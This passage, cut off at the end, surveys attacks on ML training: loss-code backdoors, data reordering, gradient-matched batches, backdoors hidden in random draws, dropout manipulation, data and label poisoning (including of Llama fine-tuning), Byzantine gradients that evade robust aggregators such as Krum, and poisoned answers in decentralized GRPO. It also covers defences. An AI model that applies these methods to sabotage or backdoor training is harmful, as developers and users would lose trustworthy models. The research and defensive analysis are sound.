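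A jump in the loss is a poor measure of lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared faults in different parts of two small language models, corrupting 100,000 values at a time in about 1% of the training steps. Most faults in the forward pass, which computes the loss from the input, made the loss jump, but the effect then faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors a model compares to decide which earlier words matter for the next one, hardly moved the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. The location of a fault made much less difference in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Xia and colleagues did not corrupt the weights or optimizer state directly, so their ranking covers only errors in the computation itself.

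At companies that train on thousands of processors, most faults don't show up as training failures. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance ran a detector over 35 million GPU-hours of its own training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three had shown up as training failures.

Even when the loss does jump, the cause can take weeks to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs that ByteDance engineers started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in some runs, at a different step each time, and not in others. The engineers took this as a sign of faulty hardware, because a bug in the code would usually cause a spike at the same step, and they did find a defective GPU. Sabotage code that acts at random times could produce the same pattern, so wrong updates alone do not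 show that anyone intended them.

Most hardware faults have mild results, but an attacker could do more harm with changes of the same size by making them all point the same way. If each of $T$ steps adds an error of length $d$ in an unrelated direction, the errors partly cancel and their sum has a length of about $d\sqrt{T}$. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of $dT$. Over 10,000 steps, the aligned errors move the weights about 100 times as far as the unrelated ones, again ignoring how later gradients respond.

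### A second objective in the loss

An attacker who wants a particular hidden behaviour needs updates that keep moving the weights towards it. Altered loss code can provide them. Let $L_m$ be the loss for the model's ordinary task and $L_b$ a loss that is low when the model shows the planted behaviour. If the code returns a weighted sum of the two, the gradient is the same weighted sum:

$$\nabla(\alpha_m L_m + \alpha_b L_b) = \alpha_m \nabla L_m + \alpha_b \nabla L_b$$

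The rest of the training program then works normally. It correctly computes the gradient of the loss it receives and applies the optimizer's update rule.

In the two-parameter network, the ordinary gradient is $(0.4, -0.2)$. Suppose the gradient for the planted behaviour is $(0, -0.4)$. Weighting them by 0.4 and 0.6 respectively gives a combined gradient of $(0.16, -0.32)$, and one step at the usual learning rate lowers the ordinary loss to 0.237 instead of 0.230. The same step also trains the planted behaviour, but an observer could notice only slightly slower progress.

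The main technical problem for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in 2020 was choosing the weights on the two losses. Their attacker never sees how a model turns out, so cannot try different values. With bad weights, the model fails to learn either the backdoor or its proper task. Their code therefore sets the weights during training, using an existing method for balancing several objectives. The method searches for the mixture whose combined gradient is shortest, which gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the example above. Unless that shortest gradient is zero, a small step against it lowers both losses.

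They applied this to image and text models. One model counted the faces in a photograph and also covertly recognized particular people. Another classified every review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker did not have to alter an input to set off the backdoor.

The attack makes training slower because each additional loss needs more computation, although the attacker can reduce this by starting only when the model is nearly finished. It also adds a term to the code, which anyone who reads the code carefully can find. At the time, however, the tests in three popular training libraries checked only the array shape of the loss, not its value. Small random differences between GPU runs make the exact value awkward to test in any case. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* soon afterwards treated code poisoning as a separate class of attack and agreed that such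 code is hard to audit.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also allowed for a third term, which penalizes whatever a known detector checks for. A penalty that works the same way has since been used on language models, where it defeated Khilar's weight comparison in 2026.

The ordinary loss is almost useless for detecting a planted behaviour. If one test example in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that example from 2 to 10, the average loss rises by only 0.000008. For the smallest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, the loss varied by about 0.002 between honest runs with different random seeds, which is 250 times as much. By contrast, the hardware faults they injected raised the same model's loss by 0.11, which anyone with an honest run for comparison would have noticed.

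## Can the same damage be done through data, its order or random numbers?

An attacker who cannot replace a gradient may still control the inputs used to compute it. The attacker can stop a model from learning or plant a backdoor by choosing the examples, their order or the random numbers, while the training program runs exactly as written. This usually takes more knowledge or effort than overwriting the gradient.

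### Changing only the order of the examples

If the program computed all its gradients at the same weights, the order of the batches would not matter, because a sum is the same in any order. But each step moves the weights, so the program computes the next gradient at a different point. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of one epoch of $N$ batches under plain SGD as

$$w_{N+1} = w_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1) + \dots$$

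Here $L_j$ is the loss on the $j$-th batch, and $\nabla^2 L_j$, its matrix of second derivatives, describes how that batch's gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum depends on the order because it pairs each batch with those before it.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which starts at 0, and trains on 100 batches. Half of the batches have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$ and the other half $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so the average loss is lowest, at 0.5, when $w = 0$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ stays within 0.1 of zero if the two kinds of batch alternate. If all the batches of the first kind come before the second at the same rate, $w$ goes to $-0.99$ and then to 0.99, and the average loss ends at 0.99. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same order leaves $w$ at only 0.002 after the epoch, because the order-dependent term shrinks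 with the square of the learning rate.

The attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' paper doesn't need to see the model or know the dataset beforehand. During the first epoch, the attacker records the examples and trains a small substitute model on them. After that, the attacker ranks the examples by the substitute's loss and supplies them in a chosen order, such as lowest loss first or alternating between the two ends of the ranking. The attacker uses the loss to approximate the size of the gradient because it takes less compute.

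The attacker can change only the order of the batches, which is called batch reordering, or regroup the examples into new batches, which is called reshuffling. Both use every example exactly once per epoch, so counting the examples would not reveal either attack. The table gives the test accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and for AG News, a collection of news texts labeled by topic. The ranges cover four different orderings, with 32 examples per batch.

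| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples reshuffled | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reshuffling thus lowered accuracy by 59 to 64 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 44 to 58 on CIFAR-100. These figures understate the harm because they come from each model's best epoch. For the reshuffled image models, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data. In almost all later epochs, these models did little better than random guessing.

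A proof for a simplified case with one parameter helps to explain why reshuffling does more damage. If the batch gradients follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, sorting them is certain to increase the order-dependent term when

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right)$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the largest and smallest second derivatives. The attacker therefore wants batches that differ a lot from one another. In a random batch of 32, individual differences average out, and $\sigma$ is about 5.7 times smaller than it is between single examples. Sorting the examples by loss puts similar ones in the same batch and restores much of the difference between batches.

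Most of the accuracy lost in the reordering experiment seems to come from repeating identical batches. The model saw the same 32 examples together in every epoch, with the same random crops and rotations. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches each epoch, as training programs commonly do, reordering lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 3.2 on CIFAR-100. With new batches, reshuffling still lowered accuracy by 55 to 80 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 19 on CIFAR-100.

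A short attack can also have a long effect. Shumailov and colleagues attacked training only in the tenth epoch. In the worst case, each batch held examples of a single class, and the model had still not recovered 90 epochs later. Reordering the batches from low to high loss instead left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) gives theoretical support for the claim that reshuffling slows training, but also shows a limit to the harm. In minimax problems, where one set of parameters minimizes a quantity that another set maximizes, two standard algorithms still converge when an adversary picks the order in every epoch. Once the number of epochs $K$ exceeds about $10\kappa^2\log K$, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly curved the problem is, the bound on the remaining error falls roughly as $1/K^2$.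 Even a fairly mild $\kappa$ of 10 requires more than 9,000 epochs. Few people train for that long, and a deep network may not meet the conditions of such proofs.

The obvious defence is to stop whoever supplies the data from choosing its order. Choi and colleagues do this by deriving the seed for the data order from the dataset itself, so changing one bit of one example changes the whole order. If a compromised disk or data loader then delivers the examples in another order, a verifier who replays the run from a clean copy will get different weights than the original run produced.

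### Genuine examples that imitate a harmful gradient

Shumailov and colleagues' third method, batch replacement, lets the attacker repeat some examples and leave out others. They used it to plant backdoors without showing the model any image containing the trigger. The attacker puts the trigger on some images, gives them the desired wrong label and computes the gradient they would produce. The attacker then searches the genuine dataset for a batch with a similar gradient and trains the model on that batch instead. Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches each time and used the one with the closest gradient. Most models had learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

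A white-box attacker, who could compute the model's own gradients, made a CIFAR-10 model assign the attacker's label to 91% of test images overlaid with a flag-like trigger pattern. A black-box attacker, who had only a substitute model, reached 68%. Training on images that contained the trigger gave over 99%. The 91% and 68% are the best results among three batch sizes, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points across target classes. At other batch sizes, the white-box rate fell as low as 69% and the black-box rate to 49%. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the best rates were only 34% for white-box and 18% for black-box attacks, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model.

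The attack depends on finding a close enough gradient. For a single gradient entry, Shumailov and colleagues estimate how many random batches the attacker must try to come within $\epsilon$ of a target value $g^\dagger$:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln p}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{g^\dagger - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the accepted chance of failure, $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients of genuine batches. To come within a tenth of a standard deviation of the target with 95% probability, the attacker needs about 36 tries if the target is the mean gradient, and nearly 3,400 if it lies three standard deviations away. A real network's gradient has millions of entries that would all have to match at once, so the attacker can only manage a rough imitation. Sometimes even a rough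 imitation is impossible. For example, if every genuine gradient has the form $(x, 2x)$, no batch can produce $(1, 1)$, and the nearest available gradient is $(0.6, 1.2)$.

### Choosing the random draws

Goldwasser and colleagues plant their undetectable backdoor through the random numbers alone. They worked out the attack in detail for an algorithm called random Fourier features. It trains a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input $x$ by

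$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $a_i$. An honest trainer draws every entry of $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector $k$, the key, and draws the $g_i$ so that each product $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or $-1.5$. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Because $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and the classification flips. This works for any output weights, so the trainer can do the rest of the training honestly on the customer's data.

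To find this backdoor without the key, an examiner would have to tell the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this requires solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Cryptographers have proved that problem to be at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that task being hard.

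A similar attack works on networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The trainer plants a direction, involving only a few of the inputs, along which the random weights vary slightly more than they should. Hiding this backdoor relies on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph. Under these assumptions, both backdoors stay hidden even if the trainer hands over all the random draws for inspection.

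The attack has practical weaknesses. In the random Fourier version, anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any other input. More importantly, in most neural networks, training also changes the initially random layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive this.

The trainer runs the algorithm correctly in this attack, so a cryptographic proof of that would not expose the attack. The proof must also cover the random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, that the trainer could prove that it sampled them properly, or that several servers could generate them together, provided at least one is honest. These remedies suit a customer who only rents computing power, but they help much less if the provider also designs the training algorithm.

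Even requiring a standard random number generator and a declared seed would do much to prevent this particular backdoor. If the numbers really come from the generator and the key is not too short, about 2% of the products $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ fall within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that 100 vectors all do so is about $10^{-170}$, so no trainer could find a suitable seed for a chosen key by trial and error. But a trainer who picks the seed could still run the whole training several times and submit whichever model was most useful.

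Another attack uses the random numbers that the program draws throughout training. Dropout sets randomly chosen values in a layer, often half of them, to zero at each step and scales up the rest, so that the network does not rely too much on any single unit. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let the attacker choose which values to drop, but not how many. The remaining values are correct, so a customer who logs each operation's inputs and outputs finds nothing wrong.

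Always dropping the largest values almost stopped learning. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. In a less noticeable version, the attacker trains a tenth of the layer's units on only a handful of images from one class, which biases the finished model towards that class. On CIFAR-100, the share of images assigned to the target class that actually belonged to it fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 61%. This was the attacker's best result in five attempts, which is fair to report because a real attacker could also choose among several runs.

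Yuan and colleagues argue that the attacker could blame chance, because an honest dropout might have dropped the same units. This excuse only works if nobody knows what the program dropped. At a dropout rate of one half, for example, an honest program would drop all 512 values belonging to one image with a probability of $2^{-512}$. Recording every dropped value takes a lot of storage, as Yuan and colleagues point out, but a verifier with the declared seed can regenerate the honest choices during a replay. The attack also weakens at low dropout rates, and the models largely recovered when only 10% of values were dropped.

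### From a false gradient to a false dataset

Data are the easiest part of training for an attacker to reach, so researchers have asked whether poisoned data can do everything false gradients can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that they can in certain systems, in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

Their setting is personalized federated learning. In federated learning, many users train a shared model together but keep their data on their own machines. In the personalized form, user $n$ also has a local model $\theta_n$, fitted to that user's dataset $D_n$, and the system minimizes

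$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \rho - \theta_n\rVert^2$$

where $\rho$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it and the local models attract each other. Each user sends the server the gradient of their own attraction term, $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, and the server moves $\rho$ against the sum of these gradients.

The theorem assumes that the system gives each user a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. A user who supplies enough honest data must, with high probability, get a local model as close as desired to the one that generated the data's labels, whatever the other users submit. The losses must also be convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and the learning rate constant. Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with gradients that settle to a fixed value if, and only if, some dataset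 brings that model as close to the target as the attacker likes.

The proof turns the false gradient into a false local model, and that model into data. Suppose there is one parameter, and ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0. An eleventh user wants the shared parameter to end at 1. When it is at 1, the honest gradients add up to $10 \times 2\lambda(1-0) = 20\lambda$, so the attacker has to contribute $-20\lambda$ to cancel them. A local model at 11 does this, since $2\lambda(1-11) = -20\lambda$. The attacker therefore makes up a large number of examples and labels them as a model with the parameter 11 would. By the PAC guarantee, honest training on these examples brings the attacker's local model close to 11, and the attacker's machine then produces the harmful gradient by computing it honestly.

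The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but gives little information about how large or conspicuous it is. In linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example is enough. But its input values have to grow in proportion to the number of users, and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check for unusual values could catch it. If the attacker uses inconspicuous inputs instead, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users. For a thousand users, that is on the order of a million examples.

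In their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. Ten honest users held 60,000 images between them, and the attacker succeeded with 2,000 images. The attacker made these by adjusting random images until the target labels were almost equally likely, so the results would hardly have looked like digits to a person.

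Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so a user's data can't determine a single preferred set of parameters. The theorem can still apply when users train only the last layer and keep the others fixed. The attacker then has to find an actual image or text that the fixed layers turn into a particular list of numbers, which isn't necessary when sending a false gradient. The theorem also covers only where training ends, so it provides no equivalent dataset for an attacker who wants to disrupt training with gradients that never converge.

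### Poisoned images and flipped labels

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried the conversion on deep networks. Their attacker knows the current weights and can add new examples at every training step. The attacker computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of some images until training on them gives a gradient as close as possible to the harmful one. Other researchers had developed this search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that users send.

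In their experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoned images could bring accuracy down to the level of random guessing while making up as little as 1% of the data. The figure is striking because such a small share has to outweigh all the rest. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples is poisoned and the honest ones have the average gradient $g$, reversing the combined gradient requires a poisoned gradient $u$ with

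$$(1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha u = -g, \qquad u = -\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, $u$ must be 199 times as long as $g$. The gradients of individual examples largely cancel when averaged, so $g$ can be much shorter than a typical example's gradient, which makes this ratio more plausible.

Poisoned images were still less effective overall than false gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so adjusting them cannot produce most gradients. The attacker in this experiment was also unusually strong, because it did not have to prepare all its poisoned data in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier attackers who did have to do so had only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks.

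Label flipping restricts the attacker further, since the images must stay unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work from 2011 that used it against support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how much harm it can do when the attacker knows the current gradient and chooses new flips in every round.

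A wrong label can change a gradient more than a flipped sign does. In logistic regression, a two-class classifier, an example with input $x$ and label $y$ (0 or 1) contributes the gradient $(p-y)x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a 1. If $x = 2$, $y = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, this is $-0.2$. Changing the label to 0 makes it 1.8, which has the opposite sign and is nine times as large. If all examples were like this one, flipping a tenth of the labels would stop progress, whereas flipping the signs of a tenth of the gradient entries would slow it by only a fifth.

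But the model in this example would stop at 90% confidence and still give the right answer. Random flips often just make a model less sure of itself, so the attacker has to choose them carefully. With more than two classes, let $\Delta_c$ be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$. The gain from changing an example's label from $y$ to $c$ is

$$\Gamma = \langle \Delta_c, x\rangle - \langle \Delta_y, x\rangle$$

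For each example, the attacker finds the class with the highest gain, then flips the labels with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, for multi-class logistic regression trained with averaged gradients, no other choice of flips within the budget opposes the honest gradient more strongly in that round. In experiments that also included small neural networks, the chosen flips did substantially more damage than random ones, and flipping 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. For the same number of flips, the attacker was more effective with access to many examples, changing a few of them, than with control of a few examples, changing most of them.

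### Correct updates from harmful data

Neither replaying the updates nor checking a cryptographic proof of them exposes these data attacks, and the same is true of any poisoned examples in a declared dataset. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a user who poisons data can even open the whole dataset for inspection and prove that each gradient follows from it. The user can also claim that the labels are sincere opinions in matters such as content moderation, where honest people disagree about the right label.

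Committing to the full dataset before training makes swapped batches harder to forge, and it would also restrict the poisoner. The attackers in the two recent experiments could no longer adapt their images or labels to the current weights, so they would need poison that works over a whole run.

This does little to stop backdoors, because the attacker can write the poisoned examples long before training begins. Enforcing a random order doesn't help either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied where poisoned examples appeared in the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they came at the beginning, further training on clean data eventually reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. When they came at the end, the attacker needed more of them the longer the model had already trained on clean data. The attack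 succeeded most often when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, which is roughly where a random shuffle would put them.

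## What can one dishonest machine do when gradients are averaged?

Someone who runs one machine in a shared training job has an easier option than poisoning data, which is to send a false gradient. In data-parallel training, every worker holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own examples. A server averages the $n$ gradients and applies the result to the shared parameters:

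$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

In federated learning, the workers are usually called clients. After some local training, each client sends the server its new model, or just the change from the old one. The server averages what it receives, often giving more weight to clients that report having more data.

### One false gradient among ten

In the two-parameter network, the first parameter is 1.0 and its true gradient is 0.4. Ten workers share the training run. Nine are honest, and they compute slightly different gradients because each has a different batch: 0.28, 0.33, 0.36, 0.39, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.51. These add up to 3.6 and average 0.40.

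If the tenth worker wants the overall average to be $U$, it sends $10U - 3.6$. For example, to make the average $-0.4$, it sends $-7.6$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter then moves to 1.04 instead of 0.96. A worker that can't see the other gradients can guess them from its own. If each of its nine guesses is off by 0.02, the average misses the target by at most 0.018. In a large network, the worker can do this separately for every parameter.

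Weighting the workers differently doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Brief Announcement* that if the server adds up the gradients with any fixed non-zero weights, a single worker can set the result to any value. A worker that may send anything is called Byzantine, after a classic problem about treacherous generals. The term also covers accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the longer paper on the same work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attacks.

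### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a minority of false values can move the result. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately. For the ten numbers above, including $-7.6$, the median is 0.395, halfway between 0.39 and 0.40. If fewer than half of the workers are corrupt, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

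To compute a trimmed mean, the server assumes that at most $f$ workers are corrupt, discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each parameter, and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops $-7.6$ and 0.51 and gets 0.386. A false value can survive the trimming only if at least one honest value is as high and another as low. The trimmed mean is less noisy than the median because it uses more of the honest workers' values.

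Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, compares whole gradient vectors. It gives each worker $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum covers only the $n - f - 2$ vectors nearest to $g_i$. The server then uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores all the others. With ten workers and $f = 1$, each score covers seven neighbours. The worker that sent 0.42 wins with 0.0240, just ahead of 0.0256 for the one that sent 0.40. The dishonest worker scores about 445.

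Krum leaves out the distant vectors because two dishonest workers could otherwise exploit them. If the server picked the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it would always pick the one nearest the overall mean. One dishonest worker could then send $-100$ to move the mean far away, and an accomplice could send a value exactly at the new mean, which the server would choose. If the accomplice replaces the worker that sent 0.40, that value is about $-10.8$. The server could instead search for the group of $n-f$ vectors that lie closest together, but with 51 workers, 12 of them corrupt, it would have to compare about 159 billion groups, while Krum only needs the distance between each pair of vectors.

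Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $n$ is greater than $2f + 2$, the server is reliable, the honest gradients are independent samples from the same distribution, and their noise is small compared with the true gradient. The last condition becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise from random batches largely remains. The proof therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and the model may still perform badly there.

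In large networks, Krum can also select a gradient that is badly wrong in a single parameter. If honest gradients vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of a million parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about $2{,}000{,}000\,\sigma^2$. A worker that shifts one parameter by $100\sigma$ adds only $10{,}000\,\sigma^2$ to this, or half a percent. A later rule called Bulyan deals with this by running Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ vectors, then taking a trimmed mean of those for each parameter. It needs more honest workers than Krum does, at least $3f + 3$ to tolerate $f$ corrupt ones.

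### False gradients inside the honest spread

All of these rules look for values that stand out. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do a lot of harm with values that don't. The corrupted workers first compute honest results on their own data, then use them to estimate each parameter's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across all workers, without seeing anyone else's data. They then all send the same vector, with every parameter shifted from the mean by $z\sigma$.

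The attacker chooses $z$ so that some honest workers will probably be even further out. To capture the median, $f$ corrupted workers need the support of $s$ honest ones on the far side of the false value:

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n - s}{n}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. In an example from Baruch and colleagues, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and need two honest supporters, so $\Phi(z)$ is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75.

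Suppose that three of the ten workers in the example are corrupt and the seven honest ones compute 0.28, 0.36, 0.39, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.51. Their mean is again 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The formula gives $s = 3$ and a $z$ of about 0.52, so the attackers send 0.363. The table compares this with the crude attack, with $f$ set to the actual number of corrupt workers in each case.

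| Rule | One worker sends −7.6 | Three workers send 0.363 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.400 | 0.389 |
| Median | 0.395 | 0.377 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Krum | 0.420 | 0.363 |

Krum selects one of the false values because they are identical, so each has neighbours at a distance of zero. The plain average comes closest to 0.40 because it gives the false values only three-tenths of the weight.

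An error of 0.037 is small next to a gradient of 0.4, but during training the true gradient of many parameters is smaller than the noise. If the honest mean were 0.02 with the same spread, the attackers would send $-0.017$, and a server using Krum would move the parameter the wrong way. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* points out that the attack depends on the honest workers' gradients varying enough. Baruch and colleagues first measured the effect by shifting every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation. This lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.1% to 89.0% on the easier MNIST digits.

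When a fifth of the workers were corrupted, with $z = 1$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28% with plain averaging and by more with each defence: 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. With Krum, corrupting 5% of the workers reduced accuracy by a third.

The distances between vectors explain why Krum did worst. In a network with $d$ parameters and independent noise, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain noise. The false vector has a fixed offset and no noise, so its squared distance to an honest vector is about $(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. When $z$ is below 1, the false vector is therefore closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. At $z = 1$ the distances are equal, but the other corrupted workers send identical copies of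 the false vector, and their zero distance from it gives it a better Krum score than the honest vectors.

The same method can plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger while penalizing any parameter that is too far from the mean, then clips any values still outside the permitted range. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image as the trigger, with 12 of 51 workers corrupt and $z$ at only 0.2. The backdoor worked on 81% of CIFAR-10 images with the trimmed mean, 84% with Bulyan and 95% with Krum. On MNIST, it worked on nearly every image with all three. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. That might not worry someone training a model for a new task, because they wouldn't know what accuracy to expect.

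Baruch and colleagues' backdoor again worked less often under plain averaging, on 7% of CIFAR-10 images and 37% of MNIST images, though with larger shifts it also reached 100% on MNIST. A server can't safely rely on plain averaging anyway, because one worker could send the equivalent of $-7.6$. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could assign one machine to the crude attack and the rest to the subtle one.

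### Momentum, clipping and honest disagreement

One defense against this attack is to reduce the noise that hides it by having each worker send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging with a momentum factor $\beta$ multiplies its variance by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.9$, the honest standard deviation in the example falls from 0.071 to about 0.016. The three attackers can then shift their value by only about 0.009, down from 0.037, without standing out more than before.

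The server can also clip each contribution, moving any value beyond a set distance from a reference value back to that distance. If the reference is 0.40, perhaps from the previous round, and the limit is 0.1, the $-7.6$ becomes 0.30. The 0.28 and 0.51 become 0.30 and 0.50, and the average of all ten is 0.391. A single worker can now shift the average by at most 0.01 compared with sending the reference value. An attacker can still shift it by that amount in every round, so the limit has to be small. But a small limit also slows training when the true gradient changes quickly.

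Neither method helps much when honest workers have different kinds of data. Averaging over time removes random noise, but a hospital that treats mostly children will keep sending different gradients from one that treats mostly the elderly. Suppose seven workers send 0.4 and three send $-0.6$. If all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.10. If the three are lying, it is 0.40. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it computes will be off by at least 0.15 in one of them.

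The problem gets worse as honest workers' data become more varied. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a 2021 impossibility theorem that such variation makes any robust rule more vulnerable, and their own equivalence result extends this to data poisoning. They also raise an ethical objection to discarding outliers, which may come from a minority with sincere views.

For personalized federated learning, Farhadkhani and colleagues propose changing the penalty that ties each local model to the shared one from a squared distance to the distance itself, $\lambda\lVert\rho - \theta_n\rVert$. Every user then pulls on the shared model with the same strength $\lambda$, however far away their local model is. In the earlier example of ten honest users and one attacker, the ten pulls towards 0 would outweigh the attacker's one. The shared parameter becomes the median of the local models, so this protection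 has the same strengths and limits as the median. In their experiments, it stopped attackers from steering the shared model wherever they wanted.

### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

The networks that Baruch and colleagues attacked had about 80,000 and one million parameters, and language models are thousands of times larger. In data-parallel training, every machine must hold the whole model. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is impractical for volunteers when the model has billions of parameters. If each machine holds only some of the layers instead, the machines must also pass each other intermediate results, which robust averaging doesn't protect.

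Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet because the machines can exchange text instead of gradients. In this kind of training, a language model writes answers, and a program rewards the good ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has the model write a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

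Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every word of an answer more likely if its $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a decentralized run, the machines share their answers, and each machine computes the rewards and updates its own model.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited the fact that all the words in an answer get the same credit. If the reward program checks only the format and the final result, an attacker can submit a correct solution with something harmful in the middle, and honest machines learn both. They compute their gradients correctly from the shared text, so taking the median of those gradients wouldn't expose the attack.

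An attacker who supplies a whole group can increase the effect by deliberately adding bad answers. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are poisoned and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. Each poisoned answer then has $\hat{A} = \sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and together they contribute

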